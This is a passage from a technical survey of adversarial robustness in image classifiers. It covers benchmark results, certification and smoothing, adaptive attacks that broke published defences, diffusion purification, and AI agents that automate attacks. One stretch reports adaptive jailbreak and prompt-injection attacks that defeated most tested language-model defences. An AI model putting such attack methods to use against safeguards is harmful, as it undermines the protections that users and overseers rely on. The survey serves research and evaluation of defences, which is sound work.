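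An ordinary network in the same ranking classifies 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 0% under the ℓ∞ attack. RobustBench has no ℓ2 ranking for ImageNet. Small differences near the top of a ranking mean little. For example, the top two ImageNet networks differ by 0.12 points, which is six images if the test used 5,000, as in the evaluation command that Croce and colleagues give.

An earlier edition of the ranking, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, lists the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues at 44.04%, about two points below the figure they reported in 2017. The best network in October 2020 reached 65.87%. The record rose to 70.69% in 2023 and 73.71% in 2024, a total gain of only about eight points since 2020.

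Much of the early gain came from extra training images. The 2020 leader was a WideResNet-70-16 trained with extra data, and the same edition lists a network from the same paper with the same architecture but no extra data. Its accuracy under attack was 57.14%, almost nine points lower than the leader's, and its clean accuracy was 85.29% instead of 91.10%. Later leaders used artificial images instead of extra photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the current ℓ∞ leader on 500 million samples, using one real image from CIFAR-10's 50,000-image training set for every seven from an image generator.

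Robust networks are also less accurate on clean inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the robust networks' clean accuracy was lower by 7.59 points on CIFAR-10 for ℓ∞ robustness, 3.50 on CIFAR-10 for ℓ2 robustness, 17.47 on CIFAR-100 and 8.52 on ImageNet. About half of the comparisons use a related architecture because no figure existed for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 13.96 points.

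These averages include many old networks. The 2023 leader on CIFAR-10 has a clean accuracy of 93.25%, only about two points below the ordinary network of matching architecture that Bunzel compares it with. But the leader was trained on millions of generated images, so the two-point gap may understate how much accuracy is lost by making a network robust. The best ordinary classifier of any architecture reaches 99.5%.

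### Would more computation solve the problem?

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness improves with the size of the network and the amount of training data. They trained networks with between 6 and 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, and fitted the robust training objective on test images to

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. The last term, E, is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. Both B and E also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones.

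When the images are good, the fit implies that network size and the amount of data should grow at about the same rate, so each should be about ten times larger for a hundred times more computation. By this standard, the 2023 leader was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation on a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 70.69% to 71.59%.

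The fit also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect generated images. Getting close to that limit would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the leading network needed. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time.

Such a long extrapolation deserves caution. The formula predicted the losses well for two sets of generated images not used to fit it, but those sets were nowhere near a billion times larger than the others. The formula also describes only one training method and one family of networks, and a better method could follow a different curve. There is stronger evidence that scaling up current methods is a very inefficient way to gain robustness.

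### What people see in the perturbed images

To find out why accuracy might level off, three members of the research team classified the 2,629 perturbed test images that had fooled the leading network. If they would also have recognised the other 7,371, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. That figure implies an average accuracy of about 64% on the 2,629 images alone.

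Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer showed their original class. An image counted as valid if one person recognised the class with high confidence, or if at least two of the four raters (three people and the language model GPT-4) recognised it. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network.

The 90.46% does not measure human robustness, because the attack targeted the network. Perturbations designed to fool people might do more damage, as Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge. There were also only three raters, and they knew what the study was about. Some of their errors had nothing to do with the attack, since CIFAR-10 images are small and blurry and the raters misclassified some of the clean versions too. The close match with the predicted limit may therefore be partly luck.

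The norm-bounded game assumes that no permitted perturbation changes the correct label, but at a bound of 8/255 this seems to be false for about 7% of the test images. A network that kept the original label on all of those perturbations would score well on the benchmark by disagreeing with how people label the images. Without these invalid images, the leader's accuracy under attack is 79.49%.

No later network has clearly beaten the 73.71% of Bartoldson and colleagues. Bunzel's survey, from July 2026, lists no CIFAR-10 entries after 2024. It ranks a network called MeanSparse first at 75.28%, but RobustBench lists the same network at 73.10%. A stronger attack may explain the lower figure, since Croce and colleagues record the lowest accuracy anyone has found. Researchers submit their own networks, so the lack of new entries may partly reflect fading interest in the benchmark.

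### Finding the exact best response

For networks with ReLU units, a verifier can prove robustness by solving the attacker's problem exactly. Once the verifier fixes which units are active and which output zero, the network's scores are linear functions of the perturbation, and finding the smallest margin under an ℓ∞ budget is a linear program.

A network with one input x and two ReLU units shows the procedure. Its units and margin are

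$$a=\max(0,x),\qquad b=\max(0,x-1),\qquad \text{margin}=a-2b.$$

At x = 1 the margin is 1. With a budget of 0.5, the attacker can choose any x from 0.5 to 1.5. Unit a is active throughout, but b switches on at x = 1, so the verifier has to check two cases.

- If b is off, x lies between 0.5 and 1 and the margin is x. Its minimum is 0.5.
- If b is on, x lies between 1 and 1.5 and the margin is x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x. Its minimum is also 0.5.

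The smallest margin is therefore 0.5, and no permitted perturbation causes an error.

Each unit that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so fifty such units allow up to 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. Verifiers avoid checking most of them by using branch and bound. They split the problem on one unit, compute a quick lower bound on the margin in each half, and discard any half where the bound is positive. The search can still be very long, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, as Katz and colleagues proved in 2017.

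### Training on an upper bound

A relaxation replaces the exact problem with an easier one that gives the attacker extra options. If the attacker cannot cause an error even with those options, the network is robust.

The cheapest relaxation follows intervals through the network. In the example, x lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so a lies between 0.5 and 1.5 as well. The input to b, which is x − 1, lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so b lies between 0 and 0.5. The smallest a and the largest b then give the lower bound

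$$\text{margin}\ge 0.5-2\times0.5=-0.5.$$

The true minimum is 0.5, but the bound is negative, so it proves nothing. The bound is loose because it combines the smallest value of a, at x = 0.5, with the largest value of b, at x = 1.5, and no single input gives both. With intervals, the verifier can certify this network only for budgets below ⅓, but the network is robust for every budget below 1.

Linear bounds track how the units depend on x. Between 0.5 and 1.5, b never rises above the line 0.5(x − 0.5), which joins its values at the two ends. Substituting the line for b gives a margin of at least x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, the exact answer. In deep networks, the errors of linear bounds usually build up from layer to layer, though more slowly than those of interval bounds.

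The defender can also train on such a bound by computing her loss from the lowest margin it allows and minimising that loss. With two classes, a margin of −0.5 gives a cross-entropy of 0.97, while the true worst case here is 0.47. The loss she minimises is an upper bound on the attacker's payoff for every permitted perturbation, which PGD training does not give her.

This kind of training favours networks that are easy to verify. If the defender changes the margin in the example to a − 0.5b, the interval bound rises from −0.5 to 0.25. The true worst margin stays at 0.5, so the network is easier to certify but no more robust. Restricting a deep network in this way limits what it can learn and lowers its accuracy on clean inputs.

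Newer methods therefore mix attacks and bounds. SABR uses an attack to find a damaging perturbation and computes intervals only for a small box around it. MTL-IBP trains on a weighted average of the loss under attack and the interval loss. Neither training loss is still a guaranteed upper bound, so a separate verifier has to prove robustness after training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) adds guidance from a network that resists attacks but has no certificate. This improves results about as much as recent algorithms do, but requires more computation.

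Another approach, called Lipschitz-based, limits how fast the network's scores can change. If no score can change by more than the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation, a perturbation of size ε can shrink the gap between two scores by at most 2ε. A margin above 2ε therefore proves that no such perturbation can change the prediction, and computing the margin takes only one run of the network. According to *Learning Better Certified Models*, Lipschitz-based methods have been the clear leaders on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

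### Randomised smoothing

Large networks need a method that does not look inside them. In randomised smoothing, the defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each and takes the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every pixel. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the leading answer has a probability p above ½, it stays in the lead for every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

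$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst possible network. Suppose the network answers "cat" on 90% of the noisy copies. The attacker can reduce that share fastest if the "cat" region ends at a flat boundary and he moves the image straight towards it. For 90% of the copies to fall on the "cat" side, the boundary must be 1.28σ from the image, so he has to move the image 1.28σ before the share drops to one half. With any other shape of boundary, he has to move it at least as far.

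The defender has to estimate p from samples, so the certificate holds only with high probability. If the classifier gives the same answer on all of 1,000 noisy copies, she can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is 1.23. If it gives the same answer on all of 100,000 copies, the radius is only about 1.9. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also makes the images harder to recognise.

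Certified accuracy falls quickly as the radius grows. On ImageNet, *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists 45% at a radius of 1 and 28% at a radius of 2 for a 2020 method by Salman and colleagues, which trains the smoothed classifier adversarially. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5. On CIFAR-10, the method in that paper reaches 44.3% at a radius of 0.75 and, with σ = 0.5, 12.5% at a radius of 2.

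The paper also reports 8.52% at a radius of 2 with σ = 0.25. The formula above cannot give that result by itself. That radius would require Φ⁻¹(p) = 8, so p would have to be within 10⁻¹⁵ of 1, which no feasible number of samples could establish. Either another part of the method supplies the rest of the guarantee, or the figure is wrong.

### Certified and measured accuracy at the same budget

For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, Bohang Zhang and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of about 40% in 2022 with a Lipschitz-based network, while the best measured accuracy is 73.71%. The gap is smaller at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Chen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of just over 70% in 2024 by smoothing a classifier built from a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. The best measured accuracy is 84.97%.

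In both cases the two figures belong to different networks, so they are not lower and upper bounds on the robust accuracy of either one. A certified accuracy of 40% for one network is no guarantee for another that keeps 73.71% under attack. Relaxation methods are still far from handling networks as large as the leading ones. The convolutional networks in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) include networks with 166,406, 416,506 and about 1.05 million parameters. The leading network on CIFAR-10 has at least 300 times as many parameters as the largest of these three.

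Smoothing works with large networks, but it certifies ℓ2 balls, and ℓ∞ budgets are very large when measured in ℓ2. The CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to about 1.7. On ImageNet, with about 150,000 values per image, the usual budget of 4/255 allows up to about 6.1, three times the largest radius in the results above. No comparable proof therefore supports the 59.68% measured on ImageNet.

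The measured figures can still be good estimates. BETA and AutoAttack, for example, nearly agree on the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, so if many errors remain, both attacks miss almost all of them. This agreement is good evidence that the estimates are sound for familiar kinds of networks, but both attacks rely mainly on gradients and could miss the same errors.

### What a certificate does not cover

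A certificate proves that a network's answer for one input stays the same under every perturbation within a given budget, measured in a given norm. On a test image, the label shows whether that answer is right. A deployed network receives images without labels, so the defender can certify a wrong answer without knowing it. Certified accuracy on a test set predicts accuracy under attack only for new images similar to those in the test set.

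A proof also cannot correct a budget that is too large. If a permitted perturbation turns a picture of a horse into a convincing picture of another animal, as happened in the images of Bartoldson and colleagues, a certificate for "horse" at that budget guarantees that the network will misclassify the altered picture.

Randomised smoothing certifies the result of a vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of an image. A single run of the network on the clean image takes far less compute than the 100,000 runs used for the vote, but its prediction has no certificate.

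Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. An interval or Lipschitz bound may show that a margin stays slightly above zero, but rounding errors in the real network can be larger than that margin. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) studies this problem in classifiers including a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers. A defender can guard against it by requiring a margin larger than the worst possible rounding error, which means certifying slightly fewer images.

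## What happens when the attacker adapts to the defence?

The min–max formula gives the defender's loss against an attacker who finds the worst perturbation for the model she released. Many papers have instead reported her loss against whichever attack their authors ran. If that attack is weak against her model, the reported robust accuracy can be far higher than her accuracy against the worst-case attacker. One defence presented in 2018 had a reported robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10, but a better attack with the same budget lowered it to 30%.

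Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) reported that result in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is complete, using what he knows about it and restricted only by the threat model. In the game, he tries to find a best response to the defender's actual commitment. If she then changes the defence, an adaptive attack must account for the change.

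### How a defence can hide its gradients

The defence that fell from 80% to 30% uses thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones before it reaches the network. With ten levels, digit k is 1 if the value is above k/10, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding was meant to make the network less linear, because Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to linearity.

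Suppose a network's input is one pixel with a value of 0.68, encoded as binary digits, and its margin is 6.5 minus the number of ones. Six digits are 1, so the margin is 0.5. Moving the pixel to 0.69 changes no digit, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But with a budget of 0.031 the attacker can reach 0.711, where the seventh digit becomes 1 and the margin drops to −0.5. PGD misses this adversarial example even though it is inside the norm ball. A random start would land above 0.7 about 18% of the time, but in a real image the attacker has to move many pixels in the right directions at once, so a random start is no longer enough.

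Athalye and colleagues get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They run the real defence on the forward pass, but compute the gradient with a smoother function in place of the encoding. This approximate gradient only has to point in a useful direction. Here, they replace each digit with the amount by which the pixel exceeds that digit's level, or with zero if it doesn't. At a pixel value of 0.68, six of these amounts grow as the pixel gets brighter, so the approximate gradient points towards a brighter pixel. PGD moves the pixel to 0.711, the real encoding switches on the seventh digit, and the network makes its error.

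Buckman and colleagues, who proposed thermometer encoding, knew that PGD would not work on it directly, so they designed their own attack for encoded images. Under that attack, a network with the encoding kept 50% accuracy, or 80% if they also trained it against the attack. BPDA, a stronger attack that they had not trained against, lowered these figures to 0% and 30%. That 30% is below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for the network of Mądry and colleagues, which has no encoding.

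The white-box attack already looked too weak in the original results. It left the accuracy at 80%, while perturbed images made for a different network cut it to 67%. A white-box attack that does worse than a black-box one cannot be a best response. An attack is also suspect if one step does more damage than many, or if it sometimes fails with an unlimited budget, which would let the attacker replace the whole picture.

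### The record since 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The table shows an example of each way a gradient can fail.

| What is wrong with the gradient | Example | Attacker's remedy | Accuracy reported | Accuracy re-measured |
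|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is zero or wrong | Thermometer encoding | BPDA | 50% | 0% |
| It changes at random | Random resizing and padding of the image | Average over many random draws | 32.8% | 0% |
| It vanishes or explodes in a long computation | PixelDefend, which searches for a more probable image nearby | BPDA | 46% | 9% |

The remaining two defences were forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute their claims.

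Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, even though the researchers who proposed them had already tried adaptive attacks on almost all of them. The new attacks did not always reduce accuracy to zero, but they showed that most of the defences added no robustness.

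Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined, but this does not estimate how often defences fail, because they picked papers that illustrated different ideas. They did choose the papers before knowing the results, and they report every result. The researchers behind twelve of the defences agreed that the attacks worked, and those behind the thirteenth did not reply.

The earlier tests often failed because they reused an attack that had broken some other defence. Others used objectives with many terms, and some of these objectives were such poor guides to success that even a perfect optimiser would have missed errors. Cross-entropy has the same flaw with more than two classes. Tramèr and colleagues used only known techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones they replaced. One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps the k largest outputs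 of each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which outputs survive, so the network's scores change abruptly and the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of a larger change. For defences of this kind, a search that uses only the network's outputs can work better than one that uses gradients.

The same pattern has appeared with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get forbidden content from a model, and prompt injections, in which a third party plants text to redirect it. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most promising for each defence and gave it a lot of computation, whereas many of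 the original tests had reused a fixed list of old attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) criticises academic evaluations for the same reason.

These attackers can write any text, so this is not the norm-bounded game, but the order of moves is the same. The best response is also harder to compute than for images. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text unreliable and report that expert humans routinely outperform automated methods. They therefore included a competition with over 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario they faced.

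### Defences that act after the attack

Some defences act after the input arrives, so they seem to reverse the order of play and let the defender move last. A detector rejects inputs that look manipulated, a purifier tries to remove the perturbation, and other methods adjust the network for each input.

A defender who could see the perturbation δ could subtract it, but she sees only x + δ and has to apply some rule to it. If the rule g always changes a given input in the same way before passing it to the classifier f, the two form a single classifier, h(x) = f(g(x)). An attacker who knows the rule looks for the δ that does the most damage to h, so the game is the ordinary one with h in place of f. Adding a detector likewise produces a single classifier with an extra answer, "reject". The rule runs after the attack, but the defender chose it beforehand, so publishing it is a commitment.

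Rounding each pixel to the nearest tenth before classification can help or hurt the defender. Suppose a classifier makes an error if a pixel is at least 0.7, the true value is 0.64 and the attacker's budget is 0.031. The attacker can raise the pixel only to 0.671, so the classifier is safe without rounding. If the defender rounds, the attacker needs to reach only 0.65, which rounds up to 0.7 and causes an error. With a true value of 0.60 and an error threshold of 0.62, rounding helps the defender, because it moves an attacked value of 0.631 back to 0.6.

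Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine such rules in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. The attacker knew each rule and all the parameters, but not the state of the random number generator. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (2/255 in the second row). The last column compares running time with the underlying network's.

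| What the defence does to each input | Reported | Re-measured | Underlying network alone | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves a differential equation inside the network | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Corrects the network's inner activations | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
| Adjusts the image by a hand-written objective, with added noise | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Adjusts the image by a hand-written objective, without noise | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
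| Adjusts the image by a self-supervised objective | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Takes one step on a learned objective | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
| Takes several steps on a learned objective | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Compares the image with a collection of others | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Cleans the image with a generative model | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

Every reported figure was 5 to 52 points too high. Four of the rules made a robust network less robust, and one made no difference. The generative model in the last row made an undefended network considerably more robust, but adversarially trained networks of moderate size do better and run far faster.

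The original test of the defence in the first row overstated its robustness. The test used images that AutoAttack had generated against the underlying network, rather than the defended one. AutoAttack returns the original image when it finds no error, so most of those images had no perturbation. The defended network's accuracy on 1,000 images was 60.9% in this test. When Croce and colleagues instead perturbed every image with APGD, accuracy fell to 52.2%.

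Detectors have done no better. Athalye and colleagues found that one detector failed even against an attacker who didn't know it existed and only made the network very confident in its mistakes. An attacker who knows about a detector can perturb an input so that it produces the same values inside the network as a natural image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues found this effective against many detectors, because the input then looks natural at the layer the detector checks.

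### Purification with diffusion models

The most closely studied purifier is DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues published in 2022. It adds noise to the image to drown out the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise in many small steps. An ordinary classifier labels the result.

An attacker needs the gradient through all of these steps, which takes a lot of memory. *DiffAttack* (2023) adds that the gradient can vanish or explode and that the noise makes it vary from run to run, and gives these as the reasons AutoAttack does poorly here. To use less memory, Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed the gradient through a shortened process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, and averaged it over 20 random draws. The table gives the estimates for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The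 first and last figures come from Liu and Wei's (2025) summary in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, and the set-ups may differ slightly.

| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack, in the original paper | 70.64 |
| BPDA | 81.45 |
| PGD with a gradient from a numerical solver | 74.38 |
| AutoAttack, tested by Lee and Kim | 63.60 |
| PGD with the gradient of the shortened process | 46.84 |
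| Attacker who knows the random draws | 16.8 |

With the better gradient, the accuracy of a similar purifier called GDMP fell from 75.59% to 24.06%, and that of DISCO, which does not use diffusion, fell from 47.18% to 0%. *ADBM* (2024) also describes earlier tests of DiffPure as insufficient. Its attack used the full gradient and many random draws, and gave an estimate of 45.83%, close to Lee and Kim's. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports another attack that left a diffusion purifier at 69% accuracy because it lacked a good gradient. A second attack, which used the gradient of the entire defence, reduced accuracy to 28.1% on average. The second attack took two days on two large graphics processors for only 64 images, so a researcher on a small budget could easily have stopped at the first result.

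BPDA did badly because attackers usually compute the gradient as if the purifier returned the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that this approximation works for blurring and JPEG compression, which change an image little, but that diffusion models noticeably alter even clean images. In one of Liu and Wei's tests, the attacked images were an average ℓ2 distance of 1.08 from the originals before purification and 3.64 after it. This contradicts the suggestion by DiffPure's inventors that it works by restoring the original image.

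Some recent papers still count blocked gradients as robustness. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) credits part of its white-box accuracy to operations that block the attacker's gradients. A white-box attacker can rewrite those operations or approximate them, as Athalye and colleagues did seven years earlier. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple purifiers for AI agents that read web pages as images. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the defence and 8.3% against one who did. With added noise, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The tests covered only 60 pages, but the drops are too large to be due to chance.

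### What secret randomness can do

Treating a published rule as a commitment assumes that the attacker can predict what the rule will do. If the defender draws fresh random numbers for each input and keeps them secret, the attacker cannot predict the rule's output. The defender has then committed to a mixed strategy, like the guard who publishes her probabilities but not tonight's post.

As with random mixtures of classifiers, keeping the draw secret helps the defender only if different draws require different perturbations. If one perturbation works for every draw, secrecy doesn't help, but it will appear to in tests until someone finds that perturbation.

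Several early random defences had this weakness. The paper that proposed random resizing and padding had described an attack on the full range of random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues brought the defence's accuracy to zero by estimating the average gradient from a sample of choices, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT). They counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten. Another defence randomly switched off parts of the network, and averaging the gradient over ten draws per step was enough to defeat it.

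Diffusion purifiers gain more from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) introduced the test in which the attacker knows every random draw, and concluded that these defences rely mainly on randomness. Liu and Wei agree that randomness explains a large part of the measured robustness, but they also find that the purifier itself shrinks many perturbations. It contracts a cloud of nearby images from a radius of about 1.0 to 0.24 when the random draws are fixed, although the cloud expands to a radius of about 3.3 when the draws vary.

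They describe the part due to randomness as gradient masking, which suggests that it is an illusion. That may be too harsh. An attacker who knows the draws has an easier task than a real attacker would, so 16.8% is the wrong figure for a defender who can keep them secret. But 46.84% is only an upper limit, because averaging over 20 draws may miss a perturbation that works on most of them. Nobody has shown where the best attack without knowledge of the draws would fall between these two figures, or that it could not do even better.

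The theorem of Meunier and colleagues concerns the best possible mixture and doesn't show that any particular purifier is close to it. Secret random draws give less protection if the attacker can try repeatedly, and none if the software uses a fixed random seed. A secret that the defender draws once and keeps, such as a hidden filter, is less reliable than fresh draws because the attacker may gradually work it out from the model's answers.

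### Adversarially trained networks have held up

Adversarial training has held up much better. Stronger attacks since 2017 have lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by only about two points, and BETA and AutoAttack give nearly the same robust accuracy for the strongest networks.

PGD training leaves the network's gradients usable by an attacker, so a standard attack on the finished network is already close to an adaptive one. Researchers have also had years to find a stronger attack, and a public leaderboard to encourage them. Their failure to find one is much stronger evidence of robustness than a single evaluation by a defence's designers, though it is not proof.

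Other forms of adversarial training are less dependable, as the results for MMA training and the collapse of one-step training showed. PGD-trained networks lost only a few points of accuracy, but that result covers only attacks inside the norm ball.

### Can a program find the adaptive attack?

If every new defence needs its own attack, a standard test will always lag behind. Tramèr and colleagues reached this conclusion in 2020 after finding that no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences they studied. They wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

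A year later, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, automated part of the work. They noticed that experts mostly recombine the same components, and built a program called A³ to search through the combinations:

1. It tries removing layers of the defended network or replacing them with smooth approximations, and keeps the version that is easiest to attack.
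2. It tests many attacks, losses and settings on a few images, keeps the best quarter, and tests those on more images until one attack is left.
3. It repeats the search on the images that the chosen attack could not fool, which builds up a sequence of attacks.

A³ always checks the perturbed images on the real defence. On 10 of 24 defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the other 14 it was about as good or slightly better. Yao and colleagues accept that a human still has to invent any component A³ lacks.

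AI agents might also be able to adapt attacks to a defence. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to test this, using 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified ones written as exercises. An agent receives the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half. In the first version of the study, the best agent on research code, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defences (21%). The best agent on the exercises, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 18 of 24 (75%).

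On research code, the Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent got 31 defences to run in a usable form and obtained a gradient for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13 of these and a many-step attack on 11. Most failures therefore came before the attack, often because the code was messy or outdated. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow. Hidden gradients also stopped agents. In one case, the agent invented a gradient for a step that had none, but that gradient did not point in a useful direction. No agent worked out how to repair a gradient that existed but misled the search, and an adaptive attack on thermometer encoding requires this kind of repair.

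Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report newer results in the published version of the study. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the defences from research code, and all the agents together broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises. The models might have seen published attacks on some of these defences in training, although giving an earlier agent the attack paper had barely helped. The figures describe models from 2025 and earlier, so they are a poor guide to what newer agents can do.

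In later work, agents write the attack algorithm instead of attacking one defence at a time. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents discovered algorithms that outperform existing ones on standard tests of language models, and proposes that defences be evaluated against at least this kind of automated attack. As Tramèr and colleagues argued, each defence needs an attack fitted to it, but A³ and these agents can do some of the fitting without a human.

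A test in which an automated attacker fails is harder to interpret, because the defence may be strong or the attack program may be weak. Only a better attack can rule out the second explanation. *CoDeL* (2026) trained a defence for language-model agents against an attacker that kept evolving, then tested it with AutoDojo, a program that adapts its prompt injections to the defence. The attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time against CoDeL's defence, compared with 18.9% against the best rival. But *APEX* (2026), which developed another defence, tried AutoDojo with a different model and found that it added little to fixed attacks. *APEX* left AutoDojo out of its results because it put too little pressure on the defence.

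## What does a norm bound leave out?

Networks trained with PGD have kept most of their measured robustness against attackers who stay inside the norm ball, but real attackers may have no reason to stay there. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a product or service whose attackers would need imperceptible changes, and found no compelling example. Making a change less noticeable often helps an attacker, but he can usually succeed with an obvious one.

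### What real attackers can submit

The table follows the way Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers, from the most restricted to the least.

| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A copy that nobody can tell from a given original | No compelling example found |
| Any altered version that keeps the content | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that does not look suspicious | A disguise that has to pass a face-recognition camera and a guard |
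| Anything that carries a certain payload | Spam, malware |
| Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Video pirates can make large changes, such as cropping the picture or filming it off a television screen, because their viewers don't mind. Spammers build whole images from scratch to get past filters, so there is no original image from which to measure a distance.

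Papers on norm-bounded defences often give the example of an attacker who slightly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Either method works in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because signs blow over in the wind. One research team tested altered stop signs in the physical world, and the alterations were conspicuous.

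These arguments concern what attackers would prefer and are not measurements, but Gilmer and colleagues also tested the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, then the most robust one known under ℓ∞. They changed only background pixels, which left every digit readable, and the network's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which used no information about the network's parameters, drew a line across the digit at a random angle. The median number of attempts before an error was six.

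An attacker who can choose his input may not need to change it. He can submit ordinary images until the network gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. The leading ℓ∞ network on CIFAR-10 misclassifies 6.32% of clean images, so an attacker submitting random test images would need about 16 attempts on average. Against the best ordinary classifier, which is 99.5% accurate, he would need about 200. Norm-bounded training makes this attack easier whenever it lowers clean accuracy.

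Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees with part of this argument. He thinks the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and reuse them. A gradient attack finds errors in an undefended network almost every time, even though they take up a tiny part of the space of possible images.

### The case for the norm ball

A robustness test needs correct labels for the inputs it creates. An experimenter can copy the original image's label if the perturbed image is close to it, so a program can score millions of perturbed images. A person would have to look at each image that is farther away to label it. Gilmer and colleagues say that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy chose norm-bounded perturbations as an easily scored toy problem and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018 the best solutions involved training directly on the toy problem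 and did not seem to carry over.

Carlini and colleagues defend robustness within the norm ball as a minimum requirement. It does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, but they argue that a model without it will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers. Croce and colleagues likewise call robustness to small norm-bounded perturbations necessary but not sufficient.

The argument works if a real attacker can make every change in the ball, as someone who uploads an image file nearly can. It is weaker for malware, because a detector may represent a program as a list of features, and a small change to that list may not correspond to any program that still runs. The detector could then fail on inputs inside the ball that no real attacker could produce.

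### One ball does not cover another

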